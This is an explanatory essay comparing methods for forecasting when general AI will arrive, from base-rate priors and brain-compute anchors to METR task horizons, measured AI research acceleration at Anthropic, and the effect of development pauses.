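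A more serious limitation, which Davidson points out, is that the method leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. He imagined a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 and learned only how staff and computing power changed each year, and that AGI had not arrived. That person would not know about programs that write software or prove theorems. Davidson's 8% is a reasonable starting point, but someone who has used a 2026 model has a lot of evidence to add to it.

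### Computers and brains

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, tried to measure the distance that Davidson left out. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

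1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, whose chess hardware was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at about a thirtieth of that speed. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, though nobody has a good way to measure that fraction.

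The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure. But he doubted that anyone would dedicate a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitating one person, so he asked when enough computing power would cost $1,000. If $1,000 bought 10⁸ instructions a second in 1998, reaching his figure would require a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings. That would take until 2018 if computing power per dollar doubled every year, 2028 if every eighteen months, and 2038 if every two years. Moravec expected suitable machines in the 2020s.

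Moravec was about right. Graphics cards that cost between $1,000 and $2,000 in the early 2020s could do close to 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, although these operations are simpler than the general-purpose instructions he had in mind. The obvious objection to his method is that a human-level AI also needs the right program, which buying a fast enough computer doesn't provide.

Moravec replied that AI programs had improved about as fast as researchers' computers. A robot could follow a white line with a million instructions a second and a road with a hundred million. Faster machines also let programs learn from examples what programmers had previously written by hand. He expected large computers at a factory to do this learning and customers to receive trained copies, much as AI companies work today. But his date was for a computer that could run a human-level program, and training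 such a program takes far more computation than running it.

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the cost of training to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* sets out her steps. She estimated how much computation the brain does, then how much it would take to train a neural network of similar power with 2020 methods. She then adjusted for future improvements in those methods and estimated when someone could afford that much computation.

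Nobody knew how much training such a network would need, so Cotra used six comparisons to estimate it. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, one was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, and another was all the computation nervous systems did over the course of evolution. Three started from the brain's processing power and what researchers knew about training neural networks, and differed in how far ahead the AI had to plan. The last used the size of the human genome. She set aside 10% of her probability for the chance that all six were too low.

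At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years. Davidson, who used Cotra's draft, gives 10⁴¹ for evolution. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³. If the amount of effective computing power, meaning computation adjusted for better methods, multiplies by g each year, the wait is

log(computation needed / computation used now) / log g.

| Computation needed | Year reached if g = 3.6 | Year reached if g = 10.7 |
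|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, one childhood and youth | 2021 | 2021 |
| 3 × 10³⁵, a trillion times GPT-3 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10⁴¹, all of evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

These calculations are simplified, and Cotra's own median was in the early 2050s, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it took up a noticeable share of the economy. Still, they show why the growth rate turned out to be so important. AI companies could repeat all of evolution at the faster rate five years before they could reach the much easier middle target at the slower rate.

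The two rates come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, but later data from Epoch AI put the figure at 10.7. She predicted spending and hardware prices quite well. Her large mistake was expecting better training methods to raise efficiency by about 30% a year, when they tripled it every year.

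Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that getting the same result took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because many groups had worked directly on that image test and nobody could yet do the same for general ability. She warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Researchers later found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones. When a reviewer, John Crox, put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's later version of the model, the result was AGI in 2030.

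That agrees with what many people in the field expected in early 2026, but their agreement doesn't confirm it. Well before the review, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified the underlying weakness, which was that Cotra used single values for the quantities that mattered most. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as 2030.

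By then Cotra had revised her own estimate in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), giving transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She now thought a less capable system could be transformative, and that developers might train one mostly on short tasks. AI had also progressed surprisingly fast.

A commenter on the 2026 review suspected that social pressure had shaped the original result, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if a more accurate figure for training methods had made the date sound absurd. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered there that she had little room to choose because she had only one suitable study to work from. The commenter replied that her 2022 revision had moved the date by changing several other assumptions. A careful person could therefore have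 got quite different dates from the same method, though this doesn't prove bias.

Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection. He thought the brain's computing power was little help in predicting when people would build AGI, because they would probably discover a different method first. Alexander argues that this had not happened by early 2026 and that larger training runs had kept producing better models, as Cotra expected. Yudkowsky's conclusion was still closer than Cotra's, since he expected AGI well before 2050.

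### Ten things that all have to happen

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, gives the lowest well-known estimate. It lists ten conditions that would have to be met and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had been met. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time, so the forecast comes partly from someone close to AI development, although he wrote it in a personal capacity.

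| Condition to be met by 2043 | Chance, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power stations | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% | 0.7% |
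| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't stop it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't stop it | 95% | 0.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the separate conditions gives the chance that all of them are met, as with the chance that Kahneman and Tversky's building opens on time, but it also multiplies the errors in the estimates. Ten conditions with an 80% chance each give 11%, while ten with a 95% chance each give 60%. A forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic about every condition will therefore be much too pessimistic about the result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

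Forecasters also find it hard to reason correctly about conditional probabilities. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each of four conditions has a 90% chance in the easy case and a 10% chance in the hard case. A forecaster who considers each condition separately will give it a 50% chance, and multiplying the four together gives a 6% chance that all of them come true. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or 33%. Once the first condition has come true, progress is probably easy, so the forecaster should raise the second to 82%. Once the first three have come true, the fourth should be raised to about 90%.

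Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did make such adjustments. They assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does. They also thought that success in AI would make some of the other conditions less likely to be met, because a country that saw a rival about to build AGI would have more reason to go to war. To allow for alternative routes, they tried to keep the conditions general enough to cover any kind of AI.

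Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition of AGI lowers their estimate even more than the number of conditions does. They meant AI that does nearly all valuable work, including manual work, at human cost or less and on a large scale. Legg's minimal AGI needs no robots and could be expensive. If we remove the conditions about cost, robots, and chips and power, their figures give about 9% by 2043. The two software conditions alone give 24%.

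The 16% probability for cost also rests on an unusually high estimate of the brain's computing power. They put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Davidson's figure, and concluded that computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains. They expected better hardware to close no more than two of those five orders of magnitude in 15 years. With Davidson's figure, there would be little or no gap to close. Even if low running costs were certain, the other nine probabilities would multiply to only 2.5%.

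Davidson also tried splitting AGI into separate requirements in his report. He kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research at 25%, and found that going from one requirement to a hundred raised the chance by 2036 from 4% to 7%. More requirements made early success less likely and so moved probability to later years. He didn't assume that any particular number of requirements were still unmet. A long list therefore gives a low probability only when the forecaster has good reason to think most of the items are still undone and difficult.

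### Longer and longer tasks

The most widely used calculation in 2026 starts from what AI systems can already do. METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. The models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, and the model may finish much faster.

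Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the number of doublings still needed is

log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4.

METR's data since 2024 gave a doubling time of 89 days, while its longer series from 2019 to 2025 gave about seven months. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose figures between the two. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

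A model that fails half the time would make a poor employee, but horizons are shorter at higher success rates. Todd's comparison of forecasts put the 80% horizon at 3 hours in April 2026, when the best 50% horizon was at least five times as long. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from there would take 9.4 doublings. If the odds of success keep changing with task length in the same way, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 as long as the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be three or four minutes, and reaching a working year would take about 15 doublings.

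| Doubling time | A working year at 50% | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Early 2031 |
| 7 months | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2031 | Late 2034 |

Demanding high reliability therefore adds between two and four and a half years. It doesn't add decades unless the doublings slow down.

The measurements are becoming less dependable. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above that. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said they weren't robust. So the extrapolation starts close to the longest horizon METR can reliably measure, and nobody can use these tasks to check whether the next doublings are happening on time.

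A METR employee predicted this difficulty in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and guessed that the true horizon on such software tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach about 155 hours by then on the 89-day trend, about 80 if it doubled every four months, and about 35 if it doubled every seven.

The extrapolation also depends heavily on the kind of task. For large software jobs that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. An AI system could therefore pass the 2,000-hour mark on some software tasks and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs, where instructions are vague and no test can show whether the work is right.

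Alexander answers a version of this objection by pointing out that few human projects need one person for more than a year, and that people can usually divide those that do. A system that could do months of work in most fields could then do most of what people do. That seems right if the horizon covers most fields, but METR's tasks mostly involve software. The AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem by using horizons to forecast an automated coder rather than AGI. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder requires from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that brings the date forward by about six months.

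### What turns years into decades

All four calculations can give a wait of decades, and three can also give a date within about ten years. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives only the chance of success by one chosen year.

| Starting point | Assumption | Sooner | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years without success | When counting starts, and the chance in the first year | Median of 2033, by Laplace's rule from 2020 | 2097 by the same rule from 1956; about 2395 with Davidson's 1/300 |
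| The brain's computing power | How fast effective computing power grows | 2032 at 10.7-fold a year | 2042 at 3.6-fold; about 2100 if only hardware prices improve, halving every two years |
| Things that have to happen | What the machine must do | 24% by 2043 for the software alone | 0.4% by 2043 for cheap AI and robots on a large scale |
| Length of tasks | Whether the doubling time stays the same | Mid-2028 at four months | About 2039 if each doubling takes half as long again as the last |

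Someone who starts counting in 2020 must believe that the earlier decades provide almost no evidence about today's methods. There is a case for starting later than 1956, because researchers couldn't afford computing power comparable to the brain's until about 2000. But a forecaster who chooses 2020 because progress since then has been so impressive is using evidence that the method was supposed to leave out.

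The brain comparison gives a date around 2100 only if spending stops growing and researchers stop finding better ways to train models. Spending has grown and training methods have improved much faster than hardware prices have fallen, but companies can't multiply their spending indefinitely. That limit could also slow the growth of time horizons. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days to estimate that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. It also noted that growth in computing power would probably slow near the end of that period, though AI might by then be improving faster for other reasons.

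A steady doubling time is a strong assumption. At four months per doubling, a horizon of 12 hours was 1.5 hours a year earlier, an increase of 10.5 hours. If it kept growing by that amount each year, it would take about 190 years to reach 2,000 hours. The record since 2019 clearly fits doubling better than steady addition, and people have often wrongly predicted that such a trend was about to end. But the 2028 date depends on seven more doublings, nearly all of them beyond the length that METR can now measure.

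## Does AI that speeds up AI research shorten the remaining work to a few years?

Suppose general AI needs another twenty years of work at the old pace of research. If AI systems double the pace and it then stays there, the work takes ten years. If the pace is double today and keeps doubling every year, the time T is the solution of

∫₀ᵀ 2 × 2ᵗ dt = 2(2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2 = 20,

which is almost exactly three years. Both cases start with the same twofold speed-up, so nobody can tell them apart by measuring today's pace alone.

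The amount of work left also matters much less if the speed-up keeps growing. Going from twenty years of work to forty lengthens the wait from ten years to twenty under a constant twofold speed-up, but only from three years to just under four if the speed-up doubles every year. People who expect the pace to keep rising can therefore badly misjudge how hard general AI is and still be nearly right about the date, provided the pace does rise. If it stays at double, their date will be too early by about seven years with twenty years of work left, or sixteen with forty.

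### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about today's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

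The researchers measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The company had therefore made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

That interval assumes one way of analysing the data. Other ways gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for why this last figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that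 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's recent internal models rule out that interpretation and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. There are only a few of these models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three that finished training between July and October.

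METR applied its conclusion only to "well-specified tasks", and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A general AI also has to handle work whose goals are vague and whose results are hard to check. If such work takes up ten of the twenty remaining years, and AI doubles the pace of everything else but doesn't speed up this part, fifteen years remain, assuming the two parts must be done one after the other. METR listed its focus on checkable tasks as one reason its estimate might be too high, along with signs that Anthropic had progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. It also listed reasons the estimate might be too low, such as evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further.

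### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same share would give about 1.2 for a total of 1.3, and 2.6 for a total of 3.

The researchers were confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not started growing faster, which rules that out as a cause of the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best explanation was a separate trend for models that reason step by step, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. People could therefore speed up progress for years by inventing a new method, without AI doing much of the research.

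METR accepted that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic credited the jump in ability that came with Mythos to human efforts. The 80% figure is for October 2026, when staff had better AI systems, so it doesn't contradict this. But it is still a guess, because no laboratory has tried doing the same year's research without AI.

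Anthropic's own staff report much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People who enjoy using a tool may exaggerate how much it helps. Yet the figure could be right and still fit with a doubling of the overall pace. Suppose researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster. The project then takes

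1/2 + (1/2)/12 ≈ 54%

of the original time, so it runs about 1.85 times as fast. In this example, even infinitely fast staff could only double the pace, and nearly all of the possible gain has already happened. Further progress would require AI to choose better experiments or learn more from each one, which people in the field call research taste.

METR looked for such limits and saw no significant ones for the next twelve months in ideas, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Readers can't assess its conclusion because Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks and most of the other evidence METR found most informative. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

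### Anthropic's own figures

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who found it hard to say how much AI was helping, defended the redactions by saying that the details would show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks". As of the end of November, Anthropic doesn't appear to have published it.

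Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models of mid-July might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

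On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 and said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but the filing adds little to METR's measurement because it is partly a forecast.

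### Later, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project has published new dates every few months since *AI 2027* came out. Readers often compare these dates as if they were all for the same milestone.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
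| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Not given here |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

An automated coder should come before AGI, so a direct comparison with the April 2025 forecasts makes those of early 2026 look earlier than they were. Both men then moved their dates earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave faster growth in task length as the main reason, and also cited coding agents becoming far more useful and popular. They gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who still held even shorter timelines. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work also moved about a year and a half earlier.

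They also compared their scenario, *AI 2027*, with actual events, which in April seemed to be moving about 65% as fast and by August 70% to 90% as fast. In the scenario, AI takes over coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would happen between June 2027 and January 2028.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grades covered many kinds of prediction, so reality could be ahead on this measure and behind on others. But the result surprised them, because less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

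### From faster coding to an automated coder

By August the forecasters no longer liked relying only on task length, partly because nobody knows what length of task an automated coder has to manage. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to start from coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They assumed that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is u today, that part doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

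d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20. These give 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The full model is more complicated, and his final median of November 2027 also reflected other methods and his own judgement.

The starting uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic employees estimated in April that AI made them about four times as fast, while an earlier METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the same doubling time, an automated coder would arrive in about September 2027 if the uplift in August 2026 were 4, and in about May 2029 if it were 1.2, a difference of less than two years.

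The growth rate matters more for longer-range forecasts, and it comes largely from the same surveys. Employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because the newest model at the time, Mythos Preview, had been unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, deferring partly to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The surveys may still give a fair growth rate if employees exaggerate by a constant amount, but if employees have become more enthusiastic over time, the growth rate will also be too high.

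After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report for their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
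| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today | February 2027 |

The runs in the last row also include the effect of further automation, which is one reason they give the earliest date. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, they got a later date.

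These results agree closely, but nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic, much of it from the same employees over the same year. If that year was unusual, the estimates that rely on it will all be wrong in the same direction. The last method also treats METR's figure as correct, although their own model had given it a very low probability. If the speed-up had a 4% chance of being real before METR's report, and METR would report it 50% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, the report should raise that chance to about 17%. The chance would pass 50% only if the false-report rate were about 2% or less, instead of 10%. The 4% may deserve little trust because it came from a rough model, but the dates that model gives now would deserve little trust for the same reason.

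The forecasters also rely on how fast the speed-up is growing, for which there is even less evidence. If AI had raised the pace of research by 20% in May and 70% in November, and that percentage keeps growing by the same factor every six months, research will run at almost ten times its original pace by November 2027. If the true figure for May was 40%, the same calculation gives about three times the original pace. Nobody's measurements are precise enough to distinguish 20% from 40%.

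### Why the feedback could be weak

Better AI makes research faster, but the easiest improvements are usually found first, so the next ones take more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Imagine dividing the remaining progress into ten steps, each one a doubling in the quality of AI software, with the first taking a year. Suppose every step makes research twice as fast and the next step needs one and a half times as much work. Each step then takes three quarters as long as the one before:

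| Work the next step needs | How much each step speeds up research | Length of each step compared with the last | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 2 times | 0.75 | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 1.4 times | 1.07 | About 14 years |
| 2.5 times as much | 2 times | 1.25 | About 33 years |

AI speeds up research in all three rows, but progress accelerates only in the first, which economists call self-sustaining growth. The second row differs only in that part of each improvement is wasted, as would happen if researchers had to wait for experiments. In September 2026 Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors argued that the feedback in AI research is weak. METR's later finding doesn't refute their argument, because a one-time doubling of the pace can happen in any row.

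Ramez Naam, a technology writer, asked the same month where the intelligence explosion was. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even while its models were improving quickly on other tests. Epoch AI's index gives him some support. The best available score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, only slightly faster than the average of about 14 since September 2024 and far from double. But companies keep their strongest models internal for months, so a recent acceleration might not show up yet. If the pace of progress at Anthropic did double in 2026, the change should be visible in public models during 2027, which will test Naam's argument.

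The limit set by experiments is the hardest for outsiders to judge. Some improvements work only in very large models, so researchers need a great deal of computing power to test them, however many AI assistants they have. More computing power requires chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. It is also hard to speed up an experiment that depends on how the world responds, such as testing whether an AI can run a business for six months.

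Those who expect faster progress answer that AI can get more research out of the same computing power by writing more efficient code, stopping hopeless experiments early and predicting the result of a large experiment from several small ones. This is why research taste is so prominent in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. METR did not find a bottleneck that would arise in the next twelve months, which supports this view, but a chip factory takes much longer than that to build.

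### Erdil's twenty years

Ege Erdil wrote the fullest case for longer timelines in early 2025. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work, meaning all jobs that people can do from a computer, was about 2045. He gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten years.

Erdil asked which trend people were extending when they predicted general AI in a few years. No test measures how much of a remote worker's job AI can do, so he compared AI revenue with what remote work earns. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year from work that can be done at home, and he put the world total at around $20 trillion. If the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, kept growing at its average rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But fast growth seldom lasts. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly, so he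 expected the growth rate to fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled.

That slowdown hasn't come yet. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96 billion, 106% more than a year earlier. That is about $385 billion a year, which would have to double 5.7 more times to reach $20 trillion. This would happen by about 2032 if each doubling took a year, or by about 2042 if growth slowed from now on in the way Erdil expected. Revenue at the AI companies has grown faster every year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, reports that it grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and at a yearly rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. He notes that this is partly because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, has become a larger share of the total.

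Erdil also argued that AI research is much messier than it looks. In his view, describing it as writing code and reading results leaves out the details that make it hard to automate, so he didn't expect AI to replace researchers long before it replaced other office workers. Because of this and the need for experiments, he gave only about a 10% chance of AI software progress speeding up tenfold within a decade without much more computing power.

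METR's doubling is much less than tenfold, so Erdil could accept it and keep that estimate. But he also wrote that he expected no substantial acceleration in AI progress until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right that the pace has doubled and that most of the increase is due to AI, that expectation has already proved wrong, at least for tasks with clear answers.

He also thought AI labour would cost more than people expected. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at about a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in long research tasks. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as machines took on work that human brains are better suited to. AI might then need as much computing power as all the brains it replaces. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, eight billion brains do about 8 × 10²⁴. At the end of 2024,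 Nvidia's data-centre chips could together do about 4 × 10²¹, which is 2,000 times less, a gap of about 11 doublings. The chips would match the brains in 2035 if their total computing power doubled every year, or in 2046 if it doubled every two years.

This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will do all remote work soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone will build a general AI soon. A single data centre could hold a system able to do any remote job before there were enough chips to use it everywhere. Legg similarly expects minimal AGI well before AI has spread through the economy. Erdil's doubts about automating research directly concern when such a system could exist, while his calculations of revenue and computing power are mostly about how long it would take to deploy it widely.

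### What a pause adds

Companies and governments can also choose to slow the work. Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but companies should slow down enough to develop AI safely. He wants legislation to set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors without people.

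Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. After training each new frontier model, it will also wait 14 days before using that model to make later ones more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that it kept releasing products on time.

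A pause adds calendar time but no work. A builder with two years of work left who stops for six months finishes in two and a half years. In a self-accelerating process, a pause of the same length postpones much more progress if it comes late. When research runs at twice its original pace, a six-week pause postpones what would have taken twelve weeks at the original pace. At 16 times the original pace, it postpones almost two years' worth.

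A compulsory wait between models limits how fast the feedback can run, so the total delay grows with each model. Suppose the first new model takes a year to build, and each one halves the time needed for the next. Ten models would take about 24 months in total, and so would a hundred. With a two-month wait after each, ten would take about 44 months and a hundred more than eighteen years. This example exaggerates the effect of Amodei's proposal, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

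A pause at one company may also delay the first general AI by less than the length of the pause. If the leading laboratory stops for six weeks and a rival is two weeks behind, the first general AI arrives only two weeks later. If the whole industry pauses, chips that arrive during the pause will be available when it ends, so the work may then go faster than before.

The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no such slowdown. If companies do pause, judging the forecast fairly will require a record of when each pause began, who took part, and what they kept working on.
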